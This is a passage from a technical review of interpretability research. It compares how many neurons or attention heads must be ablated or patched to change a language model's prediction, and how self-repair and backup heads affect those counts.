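Changing a prediction requires removing 6 to 34 components, depending on the model. This number has no clear relationship with model size, and is 9 and 34 for the two largest models. Because larger models have many more components in total, the share that must be removed tends to shrink with size, from 0.026% in GPT-2 to 0.001% in Qwen2.5 7B.

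The method also fails less often on these models, with at least one run flipping the answer on 86 to 100% of their predictions, compared with 73% for the model that Oskin trained. The paper's best-known numbers come from Oskin's model, where the search for a required set fails more often than on any other model in the table.

The required set is sometimes much smaller than the number in the last column. Qwen2.5 7B has a required set of 9, but its median prediction flips only at 32. The required set records the first flip on each prediction, even if removing more components brings the original answer back. The last column counts only the predictions that are flipped with exactly that many components removed. The two measurements also used different numbers of predictions.

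Oskin compared raw logits with margins on three outside models. On GPT-2, the two measures disagreed about the direction of a removal's effect in 39% of cases at the median number of removals and 45% at the worst. The figures were 30% and 40% for OLMo-2 1B, and 5% and 17% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. On GPT-2 and OLMo-2, the median drop in the raw logit sometimes became smaller as more components were removed, as if removing more had helped the prediction. The margin fell steadily on all three models.

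Training choices also affect the counts. Oskin trained five variants of the main model that mostly differed in how a neuron turns its input into an activation. The median required set had 3 to 5 components in these variants and 13 in the standard design. Four of the five variants matched the standard model's range of quality in tests, so a small required set need not mean a weak model.

In one failed copy of the standard model, removing a single component flipped the prediction, and one attention channel supplied 90% of the net contribution. That copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about twice that of the healthy copies. A low count therefore means little unless we check that the model works properly.

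All of these counts are for predictions with a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin found that fewer components carry 90% of the net when the model is more confident.

### About 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Counts from other studies are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has". The score was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over a set of sentences.

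To rank neurons, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the given input, then estimated each neuron's effect on the score from a single backward pass. This estimate includes effects that pass through later components, unlike a direct contribution. They ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs per task and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs.

Arora and colleagues tested the selected neurons in two ways. One test kept them and mean-ablated all the others, which should leave the score near its normal value. The other ablated only the selected neurons, which should lower the score as far as ablating every neuron would. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and selecting about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests.

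These counts treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. In the same study, Arora and colleagues needed sets about 100 times larger when they counted coordinates of the feed-forward block's output vector instead of neurons.

### Twenty-seven neurons for one sports question

In *ACE*, a paper on editing facts that a model uses in multi-step questions, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) changed a prediction by removing far fewer components. They gave Qwen3-8B the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" and removed 27 neurons whose write columns promote the correct answer, "basketball". The model then answered correctly in 3.2% of 1,000 sampled attempts.

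The test covers only one prompt, and its question needs only one step of reasoning, although the paper's introduction presents the result as evidence about multi-step reasoning. The control removed another 27 neurons with high importance scores but no readable link to the answer, which left accuracy at 59.4%. This is a harder control than removing random neurons, and the gap suggests that direct support for the answer matters a lot on this prompt. The test does not show how often removing 27 neurons would be enough for other facts.

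Yang and colleagues also tested broader groups of facts. Zeroing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for one type of knowledge, such as nationalities or capitals, reduced accuracy on related questions by over 90%. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons reduced accuracy by 9.47% in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and by 8.19% in Qwen3-8B.

In another test on GPT-J, they removed 100 neurons chosen for how strongly they activate later neurons, whether or not the chosen neurons directly promote the answer. On two-step questions, the model's performance fell by 46.2% when the neurons came from layer 16 and by 61.9% when they came from layer 18. Many of the later neurons that support the answer also stopped activating. A ranking by direct contribution, like Oskin's, could score the removed neurons very low.

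### Why these counts don't fit on one scale

The main counts differ in what they count, what the model had to do, and what the experimenters treated as success.

| Count | Unit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (Oskin) | Neuron or attention channel at one position | One next-token prediction | Removal changes the top token |
| 8 (Oskin) | Neuron or attention channel at one position | One next-token prediction | Keeping only these preserves the top token |
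| About 100 (Arora and colleagues) | Neuron, counted separately at each position | Subject-verb agreement over many sentences | The set controls the average difference between two verb forms |
| 27 (Yang and colleagues) | Neuron | One factual prompt | Removal cuts sampled accuracy to 3.2% |

Counts in one unit can rarely be converted to another. Oskin cites an earlier study that found 26 attention heads that work out a sentence's indirect object. At 64 channels per head, that would be 1,664 channels, but most of them may not matter. In Oskin's own model, counting whole heads reduces the median count for 90% of the net from 53 to 24 for the same predictions.

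How much must be removed also depends on how success is measured. Flipping the answer only requires pushing the margin below zero. The removal test that Arora and colleagues used is stricter, because the score must fall as far as it would if every neuron were ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct verb normally leads by 4 logits and that ablating all neurons leaves it 1 logit behind. A removal that lowers the lead to −0.1 flips the verb but achieves only 82% of the full effect. Far fewer than 100 neurons might therefore be enough to flip the verb in a single sentence. Sampled accuracy depends on the answer's probability against the whole vocabulary and can fall a long way before the top token changes.

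Changing the answers to many prompts may require removing more components than changing one answer. In the twelve outside models, 79 to 100% of the distinct components in Oskin's sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. Two sets of thirteen components for different predictions are therefore likely to have few components in common, and changing both answers might require removing close to 26.

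## Exhaustive subset tests: how the number needed varies with the margin

Ranked removal tries only one order of removal, so it can overlook a smaller set that would also change the answer. Yavuz instead chose 12 neurons for each question and tested every subset of them to find the smallest one that flips the answer. This is feasible because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, but it can miss a smaller set that includes other neurons.

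### The questions and the twelve neurons

Yavuz ran the test on the two-step questions described earlier, in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The margin is again that of the final answer ("Scar") over the halfway name ("Simba"). A question counted for a model only if the model got both single steps and the full question right, with a clean margin of at least 1. That left 11 questions for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma, or 32 cases when each question is counted once per model. These cases come from only 15 different questions, because seven qualified in all three models and three others in two.

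Yavuz used the patching described earlier, with activations from the matching one-step question. To choose the 12 neurons, Yavuz first estimated how much patching each one would lower the margin, multiplying the change in the neuron's activation by the rate at which the margin changes with that activation. Yavuz then patched the 300 highest-ranked neurons one at a time and kept the six with the largest measured effects, plus the next six by estimated effect. Including the second six let the test cover neurons that do little alone but might matter in combination. An informal LessWrong post on Gemma-2-2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, ranks neurons by the same kind of estimate and reports that the top few have a disproportionate effect on the next token, though it calls its results highly experimental.

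### How many of the twelve are needed

Patching all 12 neurons flipped 28 of the 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers flipped none, although Yavuz drew only one random group per case.

| Model | Cases flipped by all 12 | Smallest flipping subset in each flipped case | Flipped cases with two non-overlapping flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
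| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

Half of the flipped cases needed only one or two neurons removed, and none needed more than eight. The Lion King question was among the harder ones to flip. The smallest subset that flipped its answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

A flip doesn't guarantee that the reply begins with the halfway name, because the test compares only the first tokens of the answer and the halfway name. When the models wrote out their replies with all 12 neurons patched, 26 replies began with the halfway name. One exception was Qwen's reply to the question of where the scientist behind relativity was born, which began "Albert Einstein was born" because "Albert" had outscored both "Germany" and "Einstein".

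These minimums are smaller than the required sets Oskin found by ranked zeroing in two of the same models. Yavuz's median is 2 for both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, while Oskin's medians are 7 and 22. Oskin's test is easier to pass in one respect, because any token may overtake the old answer. But Yavuz selected neurons by their effect on the margin, tried every combination, and pushed the model toward a particular rival. The prompts also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap arose because Oskin's ranking missed smaller sets.

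### How the effects add up

On the Lion King question, the margin fell gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, with no sudden drop at any particular neuron or number of neurons. The best subset of a given size lowered the margin much more than the median subset of that size.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found a more abrupt pattern when it masked small groups of critical neurons, with the model failing only when the whole group was masked. The study measured failure by perplexity, not by a change of answer. A group of neurons can therefore have a sudden joint effect on the whole model even if the margin of a single answer usually falls gradually.

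In all three models, removing a subset of neurons together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. On average, the combined effect was 78% of that sum in Qwen, 80% in Llama and 83% in Gemma. Predictions scaled by these percentages explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. Eliminating a margin of 4 would therefore require removing neurons whose separate effects total about 5.

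Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly enough to explain the shortfall. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models had a combined effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than Yavuz's threshold. However, that threshold was at least three times the measurement noise, which reached 0.5 logits in the worst case, so it could have missed small interactions. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so a loss of just 0.05 logits per pair would add up to 3.3 logits.

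The subsets that had the largest effects on the original wording of a question also had the largest effects on other phrasings of it, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. These correlations measure only how similar the order was, so they don't establish that the same subsets flipped the answer when the question was reworded.

The chosen neurons had much less effect on other questions. Patching them using each new question's own first step removed a median of 9 to 18% of the clean margin, compared with 152 to 189% on the questions for which Yavuz had selected them.

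### What changes at a larger margin

The evidence about the margin is clearest on how many different subsets can be removed to flip the answer. Yavuz split the cases at a clean margin of 4, or odds of about 55 to 1.

| Clean margin | Cases | Flipped by all 12 | Flipped cases with two non-overlapping flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 17 | 13 | 4 |

In the nine remaining flipped cases with a margin of 4 or more, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron. The four cases that didn't flip all had clean margins of at least 4.6, or odds of about 100 to 1. No smaller subset flipped them either.

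The additive theory predicts this pattern. If the neurons' effects were additive, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer only if removing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by more than twice its clean value. Fewer cases meet this condition if the margin rises while the neurons' effects stay the same. The median reduction was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the clean margin, depending on the model. In practice, removing neurons together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so a case can fall somewhat short of twice the margin and still have two such subsets. For example, two subsets might each lower the margin by 1.1 times its clean value when removed alone, but by only 1.8 times when removed together.

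The existence of non-overlapping subsets is only indirect evidence about how many neurons are needed, and comparing the models offers another clue. On the seven questions shared by all three models, Qwen had the largest clean margins and also tended to need the most neurons. Its smallest flipping subsets had a median of 4 neurons, compared with 2 in Llama and 2.5 in Gemma. But the models differ in many other ways, so their margins may not explain why Qwen needed more neurons.

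The split at 4 is best treated as a hypothesis, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results and labels the analysis exploratory. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test, gives a p-value of about 0.006 for 13 of 15 versus 4 of 13, but it assumes that the cut-off was fixed in advance and that the 28 cases are independent. The cases are not independent, because the same questions recur across models. Questions that are easy to disrupt for some other reason may also tend to have small margins. The Llama and Gemma cases alone would give a fairer test, since they were not used to choose the cut-off.

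Numerical precision also affects the counts. When Yavuz revised the definitions so that exact ties no longer counted as flips, Qwen's number of cases with non-overlapping subsets fell from four to three, and three of the minimum sizes changed. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from logits alone, without checking the resulting text. The text was checked for four of Qwen's four-neuron subsets on the Lion King question. All four produced "Simba", but these subsets overlapped, since each contained the same two neurons.

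The pool of 12 neurons is a more basic limit. A case that appears to have no non-overlapping alternatives might have several among the model's other neurons. The selection method also favours neurons that matter individually, so it could miss a group whose members have almost no effect alone. The four cases that did not flip with all 12 neurons removed might have flipped with 15 or 20 removed.

### Zeroing compared with patching

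The minimum sizes above come from patching, which can add support for the halfway name as well as remove support for the old answer, so they don't directly show how many neurons one would have to remove. Yavuz also zeroed 12 neurons on each question, but selected them separately, by how much zeroing them would lower the margin. The patching and zeroing tests therefore differ in both the neurons changed and the operation used.

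At the median, zeroing lowered the old answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the halfway name's by 2.7, while patching lowered the old answer's by 3.7 and raised the halfway name's by 4.1. Both operations therefore closed the gap by roughly 8 logits, although medians of separate quantities don't add exactly.

After patching, nine of Qwen's 11 written replies began with the halfway name. After zeroing, six did, two kept the old answer, and three began with something else, such as "France" on the Mona Lisa question. Zeroing did better on one question, which asked for the first name of the person who founded Apple with Steve Wozniak. The patched model still answered "Steve Jobs", but the zeroed model answered "Jobs", the halfway name.

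Part of patching's effect also comes from disrupting the old answer. When Yavuz filled the patched neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the median drop in the margin was still 85 to 92% of its clean value, about half the effect of the matching activations. The neurons chosen for zeroing were similarly sensitive to wrong values. In Qwen, setting them to zero removed 131% of the margin, and filling them with activations from another question removed 137%.

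On these questions, zeroing seems to remove the old answer about as well as patching does, but patching is more reliable for producing the halfway name. Yavuz reports minimum subset sizes only for patching, so we don't know whether zeroing would need four, eight or all 12 neurons on a typical Qwen question.

### Why confident predictions can rest on fewer components

Oskin's results seem at first to show the opposite. Fewer components carry 90% of the net contribution when the model is more confident, and one might expect a prediction carried by fewer components to be easier to flip. Because this count varies with confidence, Oskin warns against comparing such counts across papers unless the predictions have similar confidence.

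The two findings are compatible. Oskin counts the components that supply a fixed share of the answer's logit, while the number that must be removed to flip the answer depends on how many supply a fixed amount, the margin. The next table compares two invented predictions in which each listed component supports only the answer and no other component reacts to a removal.

| | Unsure prediction | Confident prediction |
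|---|---|---|
| Logit of the answer | 10 | 15 |
| Logit of the strongest rival | 9 | 9 |
| Margin | 1 | 6 |
| Components supporting the answer | 20, contributing 0.5 each | 10, contributing 1.5 each |
| Components that carry 90% of the answer's logit | 18 | 9 |
| Removals needed to flip the answer | 3 | 5 |

The confident prediction depends on half as many components but takes more removals to flip, because its margin is six times as large while its components are only three times as strong.

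With other numbers, the confident prediction could flip after fewer removals than the less confident one. If three components contributed 5 logits each, the answer's logit would still be 15 and the margin 6, but removing two components would be enough. So the number of removals needed could stay level or fall as confidence rises, if the largest contributions grow faster than the margin.

Oskin's comparison of different models shows that when fewer components carry most of the net, fewer removals can be enough to flip a prediction. In four variants of the small model with different activation functions, 26 to 36 components carried 90% of the net, compared with 53 in the standard model. The median prediction flipped after four or eight removals in the variants and after 32 in the standard model. The comparison doesn't establish whether the same relation holds between confident and unsure predictions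 within one model.

Oskin's experiment on paired positions, described earlier, also removed components where the gap between two candidate tokens was known. The components' net support favored the winning token over the losing one by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight components that promote the winner changed the prediction on 30 to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. So eight removals can often overcome a gap of this size, but the percentages aren't broken down by gap, so we can't tell from them whether pairs with larger gaps were harder to change.

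Oskin's required sets could also understate how many components must be removed to change a confident prediction. The search covers only the components that carry 90% of the net, and there are fewer of these when the model is confident. The search may therefore exhaust its candidates before a confident prediction flips, and the median then excludes that prediction.

### The measurement that is missing

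No published work appears to fit the number of components removed against the clean margin of individual predictions. A first version would need no new model runs, because Yavuz has released the saved results of every reported run. For the 28 flipped cases, anyone could plot the size of the smallest subset whose patching flipped the answer against the clean margin. The four unflipped cases should stay in the analysis, recorded as needing more than the 12 available neurons, because dropping them would remove some of the most resistant predictions.

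A proper test of removal would use several hundred prompts in one model, with clean margins over the strongest rival spread evenly from near 0 to about 10. The experimenter would measure each component's separate effect on the margin, zero the components from the largest effect down, and record how many had been zeroed when the answer first changed. The search should try every number in turn, as Oskin's did, and continue well past the components that carry 90% of the net. The experimenter should then repeat the procedure with mean ablation.

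The shape of the resulting curve would show which ranking in the additive theory best matches a real model. Recording the size of the largest contributions for each prompt would also show whether they grow with confidence and so offset the larger margin.

Questions may differ in more than their margins, so the experiment should also vary the margin within each question. Rewording a question or changing the worked examples before it can raise or lower the margin without changing the answer. If the versions with larger margins consistently need more removals, that would be much stronger evidence that the margin affects the number needed than a comparison between unrelated questions.

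## Joint removal: how the model makes up for lost components

A component that has almost no effect when removed alone can matter a lot once others are removed. The best-documented case comes from a task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. The paper also identified negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are removed.

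*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work. The margin of "Mary" over "John" averaged 2.57 logits, or odds of about 13 to 1. Zeroing the three main name movers lowered it by only 0.28 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
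| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Within each group, the heads' combined effect is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, as with Yavuz's nearly additive groups of neurons. The large interaction appears only when both groups are removed.

### Total, direct and compensating effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate three quantities. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components recompute. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept its original output. The compensating effect is the sum of the changes in what the later components contribute. If the final normalisation stays fixed,

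total effect = direct effect + compensating effect.

As an example, the table shows Gong and colleagues' measurements of average contributions to the margin of "Mary" over "John" before and after removing the main name movers. The row for everything else is the remainder, and the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source | Intact model | Main name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
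| 3 main name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The direct effect is −2.52 and the total effect is −0.28, so the compensating effect is +2.24, which offsets 89% of the direct effect.

The backups accounted for only about half of this compensation. Most of the rest came from the other 133 heads, which together lowered the margin before the removal and raised it afterwards. These heads include negative name movers, which may have suppressed "Mary" less once the main name movers stopped promoting it. Some of the change also reflects normalisation, because Gong and colleagues computed each column using its own run's normalisation.

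### The Hydra effect

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, is not a general explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it produced backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt, the experiment replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the original top token. In one example, when the attention layer at layer 18 was ablated, the one at layer 20 contributed more than before, while the contributions of most other attention layers barely changed. The paper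 named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late feed-forward blocks responded too. In the intact model, they often lowered the logit of the top token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They lowered it less when an attention block that promoted the token was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

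The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between direct and compensating effects explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from weaker erasure, so the strongest statistical evidence for self-repair in this model is not evidence that one attention layer takes over from another.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, though it was incomplete on average. The models included Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens.

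The compensation also varied greatly from one prompt to another. When the same head was removed, the model made up for nearly all of the loss on some tokens and very little on others. Sometimes it overcorrected, leaving the correct token's logit higher than before. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Oskin's finding that 42 to 50% of the predicted loss occurs is therefore useful for planning across many prompts but could be badly wrong for any one of them.

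Some of this self-repair comes only from rescaling by the final normalisation, without any other component. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling recovers around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% and treat the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere they say normalisation explains up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the model recovers 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the recovery.

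Rescaling can't prevent the answer from flipping, and it adds much less to a small margin than to a large logit. Studies that measure logits therefore tend to overstate how much self-repair protects an answer.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker erasure to individual neurons. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component takes away the 1.0 but also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. When one head was removed from Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter can't reuse one list of neurons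 across prompts.

Similar cancellation occurs in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the preceding layer added to the stream. The reversal grows with the preceding layer's contribution, so removing that contribution should also weaken the reversal, which would look like self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it is unlikely to explain the results on the indirect-object task.

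It is still unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, a backup head is not specifically a spare, but moves a name whenever an earlier head has not already done so. Consistent with this, they saw backup heads moving names in the intact model on more general text. However, they also report informally that some basic types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

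### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become important only after others are gone. The experimenter must already know the main set. For the indirect-object task, this is the three main name movers, which leaves 141 candidate heads. The method has four steps:

1. Zero each candidate alone in the intact model and record how much the logits change.
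2. Zero the main set and record the new logits as a second baseline.
3. Zero each candidate together with the main set and record the change from the second baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. The variance weights each token by its probability in the intact model. If all logits shift by the same amount, the size of the change is therefore zero.

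The subtraction in step 4 matters because a head that is equally important in both conditions isn't a backup. An idealised case shows why step 1 alone isn't enough. Let the support for an answer be *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*, where *a* is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is defined the same way for the backup. Removing either component alone leaves the support at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Gong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, even with methods that use its activation and gradient.

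They tested the method on the eight backup heads identified in earlier work. The score in the next table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | Score | Known backups in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing each head in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 | 0 |
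| Effect of zeroing each head after the main set is gone | 0.758 | 1 |
| Similarity of activity to the main set in the intact model | 0.93 | 3 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 | 4 |

The main comparison is 0.941 against 0.665, but the ranking in the fourth row weakens it by scoring almost as well overall. That ranking uses only the intact model and knowledge of the main set, and it is based on how closely each head's output grows and shrinks with those of the main name movers. Even the best ranking in the table puts only half of the known backups in its top eight, so removing those eight heads would leave four known backups in place.

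The ranking depends on removing the right main set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in the logits, and depth in the model. When they used these wrong sets as the main set, the average score fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore don't simply react to any disturbance of similar strength. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the score rose to 0.983 when they held the size used in every normalisation at its original value.

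Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads help to preserve the answer. They removed the main name movers and froze other heads at their original outputs, so those heads couldn't respond to the loss. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. But freezing the heads chosen by similar activity lowered it by 1.97, so the test confirms that the selected heads contribute to the repair but doesn't show that conditional co-ablation is the best way to find them.

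The results on eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, are harder to interpret because no one has identified the backups in these models. Gong and colleagues therefore used four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, as the main set, and removed ten more heads chosen by each method. Choosing the ten heads by conditional co-ablation led to 1.9 to 22.5 times as much total damage to this behaviour as choosing them at random. But choosing heads by their separate effects in the intact model also beat random choice on all eight models, and did more damage than conditional co-ablation on three. The best gradient-based method averaged slightly higher across model families than conditional co-ablation (6.9 against 6.7). The experiment shows that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter for the behaviour, but gives little evidence that ranking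 heads in the intact model fails to find them.

### What self-repair does to the budget

A ranking made on the intact model can omit components that an experimenter must also remove. On the indirect-object task, the two intact-model rankings at the top of the table put none of the known backups in their top eight. An experimenter who removed only the three main name movers might conclude that name movers hardly matter.

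Removing the backups too still isn't enough. In the intact model, the 11 main and backup name movers contribute 3.09 to "Mary"'s margin of 2.57 over "John", so if their effects simply added up, removing them all would put "John" ahead on the average prompt. When they were removed, the margin fell by only 1.30, 42% of the predicted amount, and "Mary" stayed ahead by 1.27. Accuracy on the task was still 71%.

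If a backup has begun to support the answer, the experimenter can remove that backup, but weaker erasure is harder to undo. In the earlier example, the neuron that used to subtract 0.7 contributes nothing after the first component is gone, so removing it as well changes nothing. Removing it from the intact model would even raise the answer's logit. The experimenter can only compensate by removing more components that support the answer, which requires a larger budget even if they find every backup.

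Changing the answer may not require removing the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers and eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based ranking of the intact model, accuracy fell to 18%, although none of the eight was a known backup. With the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation instead, accuracy was 78%. The researchers consider the larger drop a flaw of the gradient-based ranking because they want to identify backups, not do as much damage as possible. For changing the answer, however, the gradient-based choice was much better.

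The likely explanation is that both the main and the backup name movers depend on information from the S-inhibition heads, which come earlier in the circuit. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered the margin by 1.31, about as much as removing all 11 name movers. Targeting a shared source of information can take fewer removals than targeting every component that uses it. Conditional co-ablation is also a poor guide to which removals will flip the answer. It scores the size of a change but not its direction, so a head can rank high even if removing it helps the answer.

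### Re-ranking after each removal

An obvious response to self-repair is to re-rank the components after each removal. The compute required depends on the ranking method. Measuring every component's effect takes one forward pass per remaining component for each prompt. Choosing 11 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 134 = 1,529 passes per prompt. Oskin's small model has 46,080 neurons and channels, so choosing 13 of them would take about 599,000.

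Conditional co-ablation needs 283 passes per prompt for the 141 candidates, plus the initial clean run. If the experimenter enlarges the removed set, they can reuse the measurements on the intact model and repeat only those made with the set removed, which are about half the work. The full procedure took Gong and colleagues six minutes on a single graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads and 48 prompts, so each further round should take about three minutes.

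Gradients take much less computation when there are many components. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every component, so 13 rounds take only 13 such pairs per prompt. Gong and colleagues tried two gradient-based versions of their before-and-after comparison, which scored 0.911 and 0.938 at finding the known backups, close to the 0.941 from actual removals. The simpler version needs just one pair of passes in each condition. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and full removal can have a different effect.

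Re-ranking by direct contribution to the margin needs almost no extra computation, because the experimenter already has to run the model after each removal to see whether the answer has flipped, and that run also gives every component's new contribution. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by the change in this contribution scored 0.971 at finding the backups. Direct contributions still miss components that act through others, such as the S-inhibition heads. Gong and colleagues did not test whether any form of re-ranking reduces the number of removals needed to flip the answer.

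Re-ranking by effect can also miss backups. If two backups can each fully replace the main component, then once that component is gone, removing either backup alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Testing all pairs would reveal them, but that takes 9,870 passes per prompt for 141 heads and over a billion for Oskin's 46,080 components. Direct contributions can reveal such backups without pair testing, because at least one of the two must be supplying the support that keeps the answer unchanged.

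## Control experiments: does a flip show where a behaviour is located?

Goodfire changed Qwen3-32B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 selected neurons, while removing 18 random neurons did not change it. These two results may not be enough to show that the selected neurons store whatever produced the answer.

If "located" means only that changing these components changes the behaviour, the flip proves the conclusion. But people usually mean more, perhaps that the components carry information specific to the question, such as the killer's name, or that no other components in the model could do the same job. The two premises can be true even if these claims are both false.

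### Twelve neurons that seemed to know capitals

Before the experiment on two-step questions, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B answer ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21 based on how much zeroing them lowered the margin.

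Zeroing all 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each selected neuron separately added up to almost exactly the combined effect. Zeroing them had similar effects on rephrased questions and lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. No answer flipped, but by the usual standards these results are good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

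Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The neurons' activations hardly vary between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from their average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing therefore moved a typical neuron about 20 times as far from its normal value as swapping in its value from another question did.

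The model depends on these neurons, but their output is nearly constant, so it can't be what makes the model choose Paris over Stockholm. The output also can't simply push the model toward one letter, because that would help when "A" is right and hurt when "B" is. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. Later components may need this constant signal to process the question, but the experiment doesn't test this.

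The success on new questions therefore doesn't confirm that the neurons were about capitals, because a signal that is the same for every question would transfer just as well.

The same control gave the opposite result on the two-step questions, where replacing the neurons' values with those from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. Those neurons do depend on the question, so substituting values from similar prompts can distinguish the two cases. A comparison with random neurons can't, because removing either group has a much larger effect than removing random ones.

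### When the replacement value matters

Zeroing is a reasonable test for components whose normal value is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero ablation with mean ablation on units that language models use for grammatical agreement. The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with near-zero average activations. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero.

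Some results depend little on which value replaces a removed component's output. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a set of school maths problems by 41%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, and removing the selected heads had little effect on general tests.

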